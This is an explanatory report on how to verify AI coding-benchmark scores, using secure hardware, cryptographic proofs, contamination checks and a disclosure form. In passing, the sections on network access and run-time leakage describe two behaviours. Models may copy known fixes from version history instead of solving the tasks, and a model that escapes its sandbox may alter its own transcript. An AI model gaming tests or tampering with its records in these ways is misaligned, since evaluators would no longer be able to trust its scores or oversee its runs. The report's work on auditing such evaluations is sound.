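Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to run a secret benchmark on a secret model. They had safety tests in mind, but the same steps would suit any benchmark with automatic scoring:

1. The TEE starts from a known software image. It creates a public key and a matching secret key, and attests to the image's hash and the public key.
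2. The developer and the benchmark's owner check the attestation. They then know that the secret key exists only inside a TEE running that image.
3. The developer encrypts the model so that only this TEE can open it. The owner does the same with the tasks and the scoring code.
4. The TEE decrypts everything and runs the scoring code on the model in a sandbox, so that neither side's code can interfere with the rest of the TEE.
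5. The scoring code produces one overall result. The TEE signs a record that ties it to hashes of the model, the code and the data, publishes the record in a public log and shuts down.

A reader can then confirm that a particular model got a particular score on a particular set of tasks, without seeing the model or the tasks. If the owner has already published commitments to an audited set of tasks, the TEE can also check that it received that set.

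The signature has to cover the score as well as the hashes. Schnabl and colleagues describe a signed record that includes both, but in their pseudocode the TEE signs only the hashes and publishes the score beside them. In a system that followed the pseudocode exactly, a false score could be published with a valid signature.

Releasing only one overall result, such as the number of solved tasks, protects both the model's developer and the benchmark's owner, because a single count is too short to reveal much of the model's weights or the benchmark's tasks. If the scoring code could output anything, a dishonest benchmark owner could use it to print the weights.

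The log could also make it harder to report only the best of several runs. The TEE publishes its first attestation before it receives the model, so a run that someone stopped halfway would leave an entry with no score. But that first entry does not identify the model or the benchmark, so a coding leaderboard would need another entry with the hashes of both before the first task begins.

### The cost without a GPU

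Schnabl and colleagues tested a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE, without a GPU. They used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per parameter to save memory, and gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. For comparison, they ran the same compressed model without a TEE and the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU.

| Setup | Tokens per second | Time for 100,000 tokens | Cost of 100,000 tokens |
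|---|---|---|---|
| TEE, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | 15 hours | $5.80 |
| No TEE, 4 processor cores | 2.04 | 14 hours | $2.61 |
| No TEE, 8 processor cores | 3.54 | 8 hours | $3.01 |
| No TEE, GPU | 202 | 8 minutes | $0.12 |

At the paper's own prices, the run inside the TEE cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's stated ratio of 21.7 fits the four-core run without a TEE.

Most of the delay came from the missing GPU. With the same number of cores, the TEE reduced speed by only 10 percent, though it doubled the hourly price because it needed a larger machine.

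The compressed model also scored lower on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, getting 51.4 percent compared with 58.9 percent for the full-precision model on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap to the lower precision and a smaller context window. Their protocol includes an optional step in which the TEE compresses a model and attests that the compressed version came from the full one, but the 7.5-point gap shows that the compressed model's score can't substitute for the full model's.

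### Confidential GPUs

NVIDIA's recent GPUs have a confidential mode that extends the TEE to the GPU. Rajore and colleagues tested it in 2024 on an H100. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters took 0.05298 seconds per sample in normal mode and 0.05354 in confidential mode, an overhead of about 1 percent. The test used only ten samples of 100 tokens each on a single GPU.

Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested newer hardware with much larger models in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Both work at Confidential.ai, a company that presumably gains if customers believe the protection slows computation only a little. They used one machine with eight B200 GPUs and ran each test with the protection on and then off.

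With well-configured software, models generated text about 1 to 3 percent more slowly. MiniMax-M2.7, which has 229 billion parameters, slowed by about 3 percent on eight GPUs and 1.5 percent on four. With standard software as shipped, models lost 30 to 40 percent of their speed, which would stretch a ten-hour test to between 14 and 17 hours. Asad and Grunseid report this larger slowdown prominently and explain its cause, which makes the low figure more credible.

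The GPU's own calculations run at almost full speed. The delay comes from the encrypted links around it. Every command from the processor to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer, so

extra time per step ≈ number of commands × 12 microseconds.

One widely used serving program sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation. With protection on, sending them added about 2.2 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.5 milliseconds. Grouping the commands removes most of this delay. Traffic between GPUs also needs encryption, and better software can reduce that traffic but not the overhead of encrypting it. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites an earlier study that also identified transfers between processor and GPU as an important source of overhead.

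The overhead for coding agents may be higher than 3 percent. At each step, an agent often reads a long history and writes only a short command, and short replies had the highest overhead in these tests. With 1,024 tokens of input, the overhead was 14.4 percent for replies of 256 tokens and 1.1 percent for replies of 2,048. With 32,000 tokens of input and 256-token replies, it was 14.5 percent for MiniMax-M2.7 and 1.9 percent for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model that divided its work between GPUs differently. Those two tests ran with some optimisations switched off. An evaluator who allowed for 15 percent overhead would probably be safe, and that is a small amount to add for a score that outsiders can check.

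Asad and Grunseid measured only speed. They did not test whether the protection holds against an attacker, or measure how long attestation and start-up take. They also used a single machine, and models that need several would lose a fast direct connection between GPUs because confidential mode blocks it.

### Computing on split secrets

Secure multi-party computation lets two parties calculate a result together without special hardware and without either seeing the other's data. In a simple version, each party splits each of its numbers into two random-looking parts that add up to the original. To share the number 7, the developer might keep −45 and send 52 to the benchmark's owner, who learns nothing from 52 alone. Each machine can add its parts of the shared numbers on its own, but the two have to exchange messages for most other operations. At the end they combine their parts of the answer.

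A language model performs billions of such operations. When Rajore and colleagues ran Llama 2 this way, each sample took 12.269 seconds, about 230 times as long as on an ordinary GPU. The full test of 5,153 samples would have exchanged about 199,000 gigabytes, or 39 gigabytes per sample. Moving one sample's data over their 24-gigabit-per-second link would take between 6 and 13 seconds, depending on how evenly it flowed in the two directions, so a faster GPU would help only a little.

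The method also relies on assumptions that don't suit a leaderboard well. Both sides have to know the model's architecture, which many developers keep secret. The most efficient versions also assume that both sides follow the instructions, even if they are curious about each other's data, but a developer that wanted a better score might not. Rajore and colleagues note that versions without this assumption exist. A developer could also use a different model in the calculation, unless the protocol checked the weights against an earlier commitment.

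### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer can run the model on its own machines and then prove that the calculation was correct. The proof does not reveal the weights, and readers don't have to trust a chip manufacturer.

To make such a proof, the developer's software rewrites the model's calculation as a huge set of equations that hold only if every step is right. It commits to all the values, then answers random checks that each combine many equations. A single wrong value makes almost every check fail, so the reader needs to examine only a few.

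*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies zkSNARKs, zero-knowledge proofs that are short and quick to check, to benchmark scores. The software converts a model into equations and fixes its weights with a hash. The developer runs the model on the test data as usual, then makes a proof for each answer. A reader can check that every proof has the same hash and calculate the score. The developer can also add a proof of the score alone, which keeps the individual answers private.

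These proofs were slow to make. The largest language model tested, a version of nanoGPT, had 250,000 parameters, about 1/30,000 as many as Llama 3.1 8B. Each proof took about 46 minutes to make, and the software needed a 219-gigabyte key. Checking a proof took under three seconds.

Each token a language model writes also needs its own proof. At that speed, proving a 100-token function would take 77 hours on one machine. Several machines could share the work, because the model writes the whole answer before proving starts.

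Code adds another problem because it has to be run to see whether it works. South and colleagues tried their method on a sample of HumanEval. If the developer publishes the generated code with the proofs, readers can run the tests themselves. If the code has to stay private, the proof must also show that the code was run and what it output, which the researchers consider much harder. For a repository task such as one from Django, the developer would have to prove that a Python interpreter ran the project's tests correctly.

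They also point out that a proved score on a secret benchmark means nothing by itself, because readers don't know what the questions were. If several models have proved scores on data with the same hash, readers can at least compare the models.

### The largest models proved so far

Another system from 2024, *zkLLM*, was built for language models and could handle models with up to 13 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tested it on Llama 2 7B and found that a proof of one inference took 388.3 seconds to make and 2.36 seconds to check. The paper also proposes a faster method that records the calculation in 5.8 milliseconds and later reveals a small sample of it, but this gives a weaker guarantee and the sample includes some of the model's weights.

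*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) generates proofs of Qwen2.5-32B's output on a single GPU. Each proof covers every token of a reply, including the random choices and the point where the model stopped. A proof for 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds and cost about 6.4 cents, and one for 16,384 tokens took 398 seconds. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model.

This is not a zero-knowledge proof, and Solberg recommends it for open-weight models and for auditors. About 19,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights. If a coding agent needed a proof for every step and took 70 steps per task, one pass through the 276 commercial tasks of SWE-bench Pro would exceed that number. The proofs can also reveal the prompts, so the tasks' owner could not publish the proofs without exposing the tasks.

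Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which hides the model's weights. According to Solberg, who works on a competing system, FlashProve has proved inference with Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400.7 billion parameters that uses about 16 billion of them for each token. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times.

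FlashProve works on windows of 1,024 tokens, and by default each proof checks only the token that follows the window. On one H100 it processes about 111 tokens a second, so each checked token takes roughly nine seconds. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard that doesn't require each token to be the model's first choice. It does not check random sampling, and a shortened reply passes as if it were complete.

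Maverick seems to be the largest model for which anyone has published such measurements. This is uncertain because *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a provable version of a DeepSeek model, and some DeepSeek models are larger.

| System | Largest model | What one proof checks | Time to make a proof | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | 250,000 parameters | One token | 46 minutes | Yes |
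| *zkLLM* | 13 billion | One inference | 6.5 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model | Yes |
| Solberg | 32 billion | A whole reply | 1.5 minutes for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion | One token by default | About 9 seconds, in batches of 24 | Yes |

Both recent systems prove the computations of a whole-number version of the model. Ordinary models use rounded decimal arithmetic, whose results can vary slightly with the hardware and with how the server groups requests. The whole-number version always gives the same result, but it sometimes behaves differently from the original. Solberg found that the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B ranked the same next token first at 86.3 percent of positions. For FlashProve, the figures were 93.2 and 90.6 percent on two sets of text.

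One different token can change the rest of a program, so the two versions will often write different code for the same task. Their overall scores may still be close. For two Qwen3 models, the whole-number version scored within 1.7 points of the original on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic. But the proof covers only the whole-number version's score, so it applies to the service customers use only if the developer sells that version.

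*FlashProve-Next* (Liang Song, 2026) tries to avoid this by generating proofs for replies from ordinary serving software, with its usual arithmetic and random sampling. The models are mostly small so far, and a proof for one with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds.

### Proving a coding agent's score

An attested coding test has to run the model, the harness, a container for each task and a separate container for grading inside the TEE, so that the model's developer can't read the tasks and the benchmark's owner can't read the weights.

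One option would be to run the model in a TEE with several GPUs, and the harness and containers in a second TEE on ordinary processors. Each would check the other's attestation before opening an encrypted connection. The second TEE would keep the hidden tests out of the agent's container, apply each finished patch to a clean copy and grade it there. The signed record would include the harness version, network rules and time limits as well as the hashes.

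The record could also include a hash of every transcript. When the owner retired a task and published its transcript, outsiders could use the hash to check that nobody had changed the transcript since the test. A program that searches transcripts for looked-up answers could also run inside the TEE and release only the number of suspicious runs. Outsiders would no longer have to trust the evaluator to report that number correctly, but they would still need to know how accurate the program was.

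| Part of the test | Secure hardware | Zero-knowledge proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Up to 397 billion parameters on eight GPUs | Up to 400.7 billion parameters |
| Long input | 32,000 tokens | 1,024 tokens, or 16,384 without hiding the weights |
| Tools and containers | Prototype platform for agents | Early research on agents |
| Private grading of code | No published example for repository tasks | No published example for repository tasks |
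| Signed or proved benchmark score | An 8-billion-parameter model on question-and-answer tests | Small models |

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes Omega, the agent platform in the table. Omega isolates agents, models and users' data from one another inside TEEs, and attests to what is running. This provides much of the infrastructure a coding test needs, but nobody appears to have combined it with a hidden set of repository tasks, a large closed model and a signed score.

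The remaining work on secure hardware looks more like engineering than research. Containers already run on ordinary processors, and the machines that protect large models have enough memory to run them. The practical difficulties are that a restart could interrupt a long run and that the owner would have to store software downloads in advance.

Cryptographic proofs are much further from being practical for coding agents. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier systems proved only the model's own calculation, so a dishonest provider could invent a tool's output to steer what the agent does next. They are working on proofs that also cover tool calls.

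Computing time is a second obstacle. If an agent wrote 20,000 tokens on one task, FlashProve's default method would need about 51 hours of GPU time to check them all, even without the 1,024-token limit. The optional method would take about three minutes at the same speed, but an agent that opens a few source files will soon have far more than 1,024 tokens in its context.

A mixed system may become practical sooner. The developer would prove cryptographically that the replies came from the model, and a TEE would run the containers and tests. The developer would not have to put its weights on someone else's hardware, but readers would still have to trust the chip manufacturer for the grading.

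### What a valid record leaves unproved

An attestation shows that certain software processed certain data, but not whether the tests are fair. A TEE would run the faulty Open Library task exactly as written and reject a correct answer every time. Attestations can still help with auditing. If the owner runs a program that counts tasks whose gold patch fails, an attestation can show that the program ran without tampering and on the whole committed set.

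A valid attestation also cannot show that the model had never seen the tasks. A TEE stops the developer from logging the tasks during this test, but an earlier test through an API may have exposed them, or the developer may have trained on the public code they are based on.

A proof of training could in principle close this gap. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes zero-knowledge proofs of training for language models with up to 13 billion parameters. Each measured check covered 512 tokens and took between 15.7 and 130.6 seconds, depending on the model. Spot checks of this size would almost certainly miss a few hundred benchmark tasks among trillions of training tokens. Even a proof of the entire training run would have to be paired with a search of the data, which could miss rewritten copies of a task.

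The hardware may also be vulnerable to attack. Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks on TEEs that use malicious interrupts, deceptive memory addresses and side-channel leaks. The signed measurements in an attestation identify the firmware and software, so readers can reject attestations from affected versions once researchers discover a weakness. Rejecting them does not undo the leak of any tasks or weights that an attacker has already copied.

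Some attacks on secure hardware need physical access, so security still depends partly on who hosts the machine. A model developer with access could try to read the tasks or forge a score, and a benchmark owner could try to copy the model's weights. A host with no stake in the result would be safer than either.

Readers must also trust the hardware's manufacturer. The prototype relies on Amazon, which designs the TEE and runs the cloud service. Amazon also develops AI models, so it would be a poor choice as the only guarantor of a leaderboard that included them. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on several manufacturers' hardware, so that each reader can choose which attestation to believe. However, each extra machine is another place where the tasks and weights could leak.

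### Checking that customers get the tested model

A developer could submit a special version of its model for the test and sell a cheaper one. The signed record contains a hash of the tested model's weights, but customers who use an API never see the weights of the model they are using, so they can't check them against the hash.

Schnabl and colleagues address this with attested inference, in which a TEE also runs the model for customers. The TEE first downloads the record of the test. When the developer loads a model, the TEE calculates its hash and shuts down if the hash doesn't match the one in the record. The customer sends an encrypted prompt and receives the reply with an attestation that links the model's hash, the prompt, the reply and the test score. The customer's software could check this attestation automatically, and the customer could later show it to a regulator as evidence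 of a fault that the audit had missed.

On current GPUs, this might slow the service by only a few percent. Developers would have to run their commercial service on confidential hardware and retest a model whenever they changed its weights. Even with the same weights, a developer could change what customers get by giving the model less time to reason or changing its general instructions. To rule that out, the attestation would have to cover those settings, and the test would have to use the same ones.

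Customers could also check only some replies. South and colleagues propose that the developer answer at once and keep the data needed to produce a proof if a customer later challenges the reply. If a developer used a cheaper model for 10 percent of its replies, challenging 30 replies at random would catch it about 96 percent of the time. The developer must not know in advance which replies customers will challenge. At FlashProve's overhead of 70 to 95 times, proving one reply in a thousand would add roughly 7 to 10 percent to the cost of running the model.

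## Judging a published score

Most people encounter a coding score as a single number in a product announcement, without attestation or proof. How far they can rely on it depends on the answers to seven questions. It helps to ask them in order, because studying the harness behind a score is pointless if the score comes from a different test than the reader has in mind.

### Which test it was, and who ran it

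A benchmark's name rarely identifies which tasks a model was tested on. "SWE-bench Pro" can mean the 731 public tasks, the 276 commercial ones or the repaired tasks of the second version. If an announcement does not name the split and version, readers cannot tell whether the developer could have trained on the tasks or which other scores are comparable.

The model name attached to a score can be just as imprecise. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. When Fable's safety filters flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. R&D World (2026), citing Anthropic's system card, lists 80.3 percent on SWE-bench Pro for Mythos 5 and 80.0 for Fable 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives 80.3 as Fable's score. That discrepancy is harmless, but the two models' scores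 differ more on Terminal-Bench. There, according to Digital Applied (2026), the filters interrupted 20.9 percent of Fable's runs and Opus 4.8 took over partway. Fable scored 84.3 percent and Mythos 88.0.

It also matters who ran the model, which can vary within one table. Digital Applied reports that Anthropic copied its competitors' scores from their own publications, so the 58.6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comes from OpenAI's harness and settings. If an announcement leaves this out, readers may attribute a gap entirely to the models when part of it comes from differences in how they were tested.

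For a hidden test, readers should also ask what test material reached the developer. Anthropic announced in June that it would keep all traffic to Mythos-class models for 30 days and would not train on it. An evaluator who runs secret tasks on one of these models can't get the immediate deletion that a no-retention agreement promises.

### Harness, network access and attempts

Readers also need to know the harness and budget behind a score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark. According to EconoTimes (2026), ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, recorded that figure with a "Provider Adapter" and 62.7 percent with its standard harness.

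Coding scores vary in the same way. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 scored 69.2 percent in Anthropic's figures and 87.1 percent in the standard harness that Jain describes at Cursor. That 18-point gap is larger than the 11-point gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 in Anthropic's table. Unless the harness and budget are reported, readers cannot tell whether the model reached the limit of its ability or the tester stopped it first. Angulo and colleagues advise testers to say if scores were still rising at the largest budget. Readers can then treat the result as a lower bound.

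Readers should then look for a statement of whether the model had access to the network and version history. If there is none, the model may have copied any of its successful patches on a public task. No standard correction exists, because blocking this access lowers some models' scores far more than others'. In Superconductor's ten-task benchmark, Cursor's Composer 2.5 fell from 8th place to 16th after Superconductor locked the version history, though with so few tasks some of that fall may be chance. An instruction not to look up answers is no substitute for blocking access. Angulo and colleagues exclude such instructions from their list of controls because they work only if the model obeys them.

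The number of attempts matters less than how the tester combined their results. Suppose a model always solves half of the tasks, never solves 30 percent, and has an even chance of solving the remaining 20 percent on each attempt. Its average score is 60 percent. If the tester gives it five attempts at each task and counts the task as solved when any attempt succeeds, it scores about 69 percent. If a report mentions only "five attempts", readers can't tell which score it gives. Digital Applied says that Anthropic averaged five trials, which is the fairer choice.

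### Audits and records

Because hidden tests are often faulty, readers should ask who checked the tasks, how many they checked, and whether the benchmark's owner repaired the faulty ones before the run. Owners now have less excuse for skipping this work, because *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI agent that examines tasks one by one for problems such as hidden dependencies on the computing environment. If nobody has audited the tasks, readers can still compare models whose scores differ by 30 points, but should give little weight to a three-point gap.

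The last question is what outsiders can inspect. Transcripts and grades for each task are the most useful records. For a hidden test, an attestation or a promise to publish retired tasks is better than nothing. Without any record, outsiders have to trust whoever answered the earlier questions.

Benchmark papers often omit details that outsiders need to check a score. Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scored twelve well-known papers on how fully they disclosed the benchmark, harness, model settings, costs and types of failure. The eight papers on agents averaged 0.38 out of 1, and the four on older question-and-answer tests averaged 0.66. None of the eight gave the cost of running the models, and none fully identified the container image by its contents. Ghaderi did all the scoring alone in a single pass, so the averages are rough, but checking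 whether a paper gives a cost figure takes little judgement.

### A form that accepts "unknown"

Angulo and colleagues propose publishing each score with a four-field form, one part of which records network access and transcript review.

| Field | A complete entry | If the reporter cannot complete it |
|---|---|---|
| Results by subgroup | The grouping, who chose it and when, and each group's size, score and margin of error | Say that the successes may be concentrated in an easy group |
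| Effort allowed | The harness and its version, the budget, the number of attempts and how the reporter combined them | Say what the score does not show about the model's limits |
| Contamination controls | "Controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable" for each of the five types | Write "not controlled" or "unknown", with a reason |
| Regeneration | Whether others can produce new tasks by the same procedure | Name a date after which scores will no longer be comparable |

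For a coding benchmark, the obvious subgroups are repositories and programming languages. On SWE-bench Pro, a breakdown by repository would be more useful to readers than an average with another decimal place, because a few easy repositories can lift the average.

The five types are the four routes into training data plus run-time leakage. An entry of "unknown" should give one of three reasons: nobody in the reporter's position could know, the reporter did not check, or the reporter knows but must keep it confidential. An outside evaluator often can't find out whether a closed model trained on the tasks, their source or a later solution, because only the developer has the training data. But the evaluator can test altered versions of the tasks and read the transcripts, so "unknown" beside the two types these checks cover usually means that nobody looked.

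The reporter may write "controlled" for run-time leakage only if every possible channel was covered, which requires monitoring from outside the sandbox, since a model that escapes can alter its own transcript. Angulo and colleagues give a sample record from a genomics benchmark with the network off and the transcripts reviewed, but no outside monitoring. The entry is marked "controlled", so the software that checks completed forms flags it, and under the rule it becomes "unknown".

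Nobody verifies the answers given on the form. Angulo and colleagues acknowledge that it makes a missing claim easy to notice but doesn't prevent a false one. The form also has no field for faulty tests, which they say need a separate record.

### What 38 documents left out

Angulo and colleagues had two outside readers, or coders, look for all of this information in 41 documents. In each, the coders examined the first capability score in the main text, even when a later one was better documented, so the results reflect ordinary practice. Three documents were unsuitable, and the table shows how many of the other 38 gave full details.

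| Information | System cards (12) | Benchmark papers (19) | Third-party reports (7) | All (38) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results by subgroup | 0% | 63% | 43% | 39% |
| Effort allowed | 0% | 21% | 14% | 13% |
| Whether the tasks were in training data | 0% | 11% | 0% | 5% |
| Regeneration | 0% | 21% | 0% | 11% |

None of the documents addressed all five contamination types. Although 92 percent mentioned something about the effort allowed, only 13 percent (five documents) earned full marks for it. Full marks required an identifiable harness and at least two further details, such as the budget and the number of attempts.

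Angulo and colleagues predicted that system cards would report effort more often than benchmark papers do, but found the reverse. They point out that a system card covers dozens of tests in limited space, which explains the omission. It is still a problem for readers, because they are most likely to see a score in material drawn from a system card.

### Why the coders disagreed

The two coders gave the same answer 65 percent of the time in the main part of the audit. In much of that agreement, both had marked that a document gave no information on an item, so Angulo and colleagues also report kappa, which is 0 when coders agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa for the eight items ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, with a median of 0.21. When one coder marked five documents twice, the two sets of marks had a kappa of 0.84, which suggests that carelessness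 was not the main reason the coders disagreed.

Kappa also falls when nearly every answer is the same. The coders agreed 79 percent of the time on whether documents considered contamination through source material, but their kappa was 0.00 because almost every answer was "absent". This effect cannot explain the poor agreement on subgroups and run-time leakage. In 10 of the 18 remaining disagreements about run-time leakage, the coders differed over whether the item applied. The organisers sent both coders the same clarification, and both changed their marking, but their agreement did not improve.

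One of the paper's authors settled the 98 disputed entries, so the percentages are approximate. The low agreement weakens the audit more than the form, because a coder has to infer from someone else's report whether the harness is sufficiently identified, whereas the person who ran the test knows which harness it was. But that person still has to decide whether run-time leakage was possible. Angulo and colleagues wrote stricter rules for this decision after seeing the disagreements, but they have not yet tested them. They also have not studied how evaluators complete the form or how readers understand it. For now, the form works well as a checklist, but two companies that both write "controlled" may mean different things.

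### No leaderboard without an audit trail

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail", which would supply the record of faulty tests that the form lacks. Each score would come with an account of how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the owner did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. The trail would also include a second score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

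Ganhotra's best evidence is that companies already have some of this information. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it added a note to the SWE-bench Pro score saying that labs had seen evidence of memorisation. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it said its memorisation screens had flagged some problems in three SWE-bench benchmarks. A company with a list of suspect tasks can easily recalculate its score without them, and readers would learn more from the recalculated score than from a footnote.

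The norm would also cover companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1 percent on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5 percent for GPT-5.4, without disclosing what the tasks were or how they were vetted. An audit trail would help less here than on a public benchmark, because outsiders could read the company's account of its review but not repeat the review. To check it, they would need the company to release a random sample of the tasks or give access to an auditor they trust.

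Ganhotra does not explain what would make companies comply, and a company with a high score has little reason to disclose the faults behind it. Large customers could probably do the most to change that by asking for the trail before they buy. The proposal also focuses on the tasks and leaks, so readers would still need something like Angulo and colleagues' form to find the harness, budget and attempts.

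### Can an honest solver reach 80 percent?

Faulty tasks limit how high a model can score without luck or inside knowledge. OpenAI published fault rates from its audit of SWE-bench Pro but no such limit, so the estimate below is this report's own calculation from OpenAI's figures.

Human reviewers judged 34.1 percent of the public tasks broken. For 9.4 percent of the benchmark, the most common complaint was weak tests, which an honest solver can pass. If nobody could fairly pass the rest of the broken tasks, the highest honest score would be

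100 − (34.1 − 9.4) = 75.3 percent.

The review by AI agents led to almost the same limit, 76.7 percent. It found 27.4 percent of the tasks broken, including 4.1 percent whose main problem was weak tests.

Based on the human review, an honest solver could pass about 551 of the tasks but not the other 180. The last two columns show how many of those 180 each model must have passed to get its score.

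| Reported score | Model and tester | Tasks passed | If it passed all 551 others | If it passed 90% of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.3% | Mythos 5, Anthropic | 587 | 36 | 91 |
| 87.1% | Opus 4.8, Cursor's standard harness | 637 | 86 | 141 |
| 73.0% | Opus 4.8, Cursor's sealed harness | 534 | 0 | 38 |

A model that remembers or copies the original fix will pass many of the 180. This is consistent with Opus 4.8's score dropping below the limit when Cursor sealed the environment. Cursor did not test Mythos 5, so there is no score from a sealed environment to compare with the model's 80.3 percent.

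OpenAI found serious faults in 82 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Mythos 5 scored 95.5 percent on the benchmark, so it must have passed about 60 of the faulty tasks even if it solved all the others.

None of this proves that a model cheated or had memorised anything. A strong model can pass some "broken" tasks by guessing the unstated requirements from conventions in the surrounding code. If Mythos 5 solved every sound task in SWE-bench Pro, it would need to guess right on only one faulty task in five. If it solved 90 percent of the sound tasks, it would need to guess right on half of the faulty ones, which is harder to believe. The reviewers may also have been too severe. If a third of the 180 tasks were fair, the limit would rise to about 84 percent and a score of 80.3 would be unremarkable. But any faults among the tasks that OpenAI's filter passed would lower the limit.

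Results for individual tasks would be much better evidence than the total, since they could show whether a model had supplied arbitrary names that the task's description omits. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders can't easily look for such cases.

### The form filled in for one announcement

Anthropic's June announcement presents its benchmark scores in an image of a table. An outsider filled in the form below for the SWE-bench Pro score from the announcement's main text, so "unknown" means only that the text does not give the answer. The separate *System Card* (2026) may give more detail.

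| Field | Entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Results by subgroup | None | The text gives no breakdown by repository or language |
| Effort allowed | Harness and limits unknown | Digital Applied attributes three settings to the system card: maximum effort, default sampling and an average of five trials |
| The item | Unknown | The public tasks came out about nine months before the model, and the text mentions no check for them |
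| The source | Not controlled | The public tasks come from open-source repositories |
| The later event | Unknown | The text gives no date for the end of the training data |
| The pattern | Unknown | The text gives no scores on altered tasks |
| Run-time leakage | Unknown | The text does not mention network access or transcript review for this test |
| Regeneration | Fixed list of tasks | The text mentions no way to produce new ones |

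The announcement's text does not name the split either. The figure seems to refer to the 731 tasks in the public split, judging by OpenAI's account of that split, where the best score had reached 80.3 percent. The checking software would warn that the harness and subgroups are missing.

The lead over Opus 4.8 is fairly good evidence of progress, because Anthropic published both figures in one system card and presumably ran both models similarly, though the newer model may have memorised more. The lead over GPT-5.5 is weaker evidence, because each company used its own setup. Readers can infer little from the 80.3 percent itself about how often the model would fix a new bug in a private code base. The score also doesn't apply to the current version, Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Someone choosing a coding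 assistant would learn more by trying both companies' current models on a few dozen recent bugs of their own.
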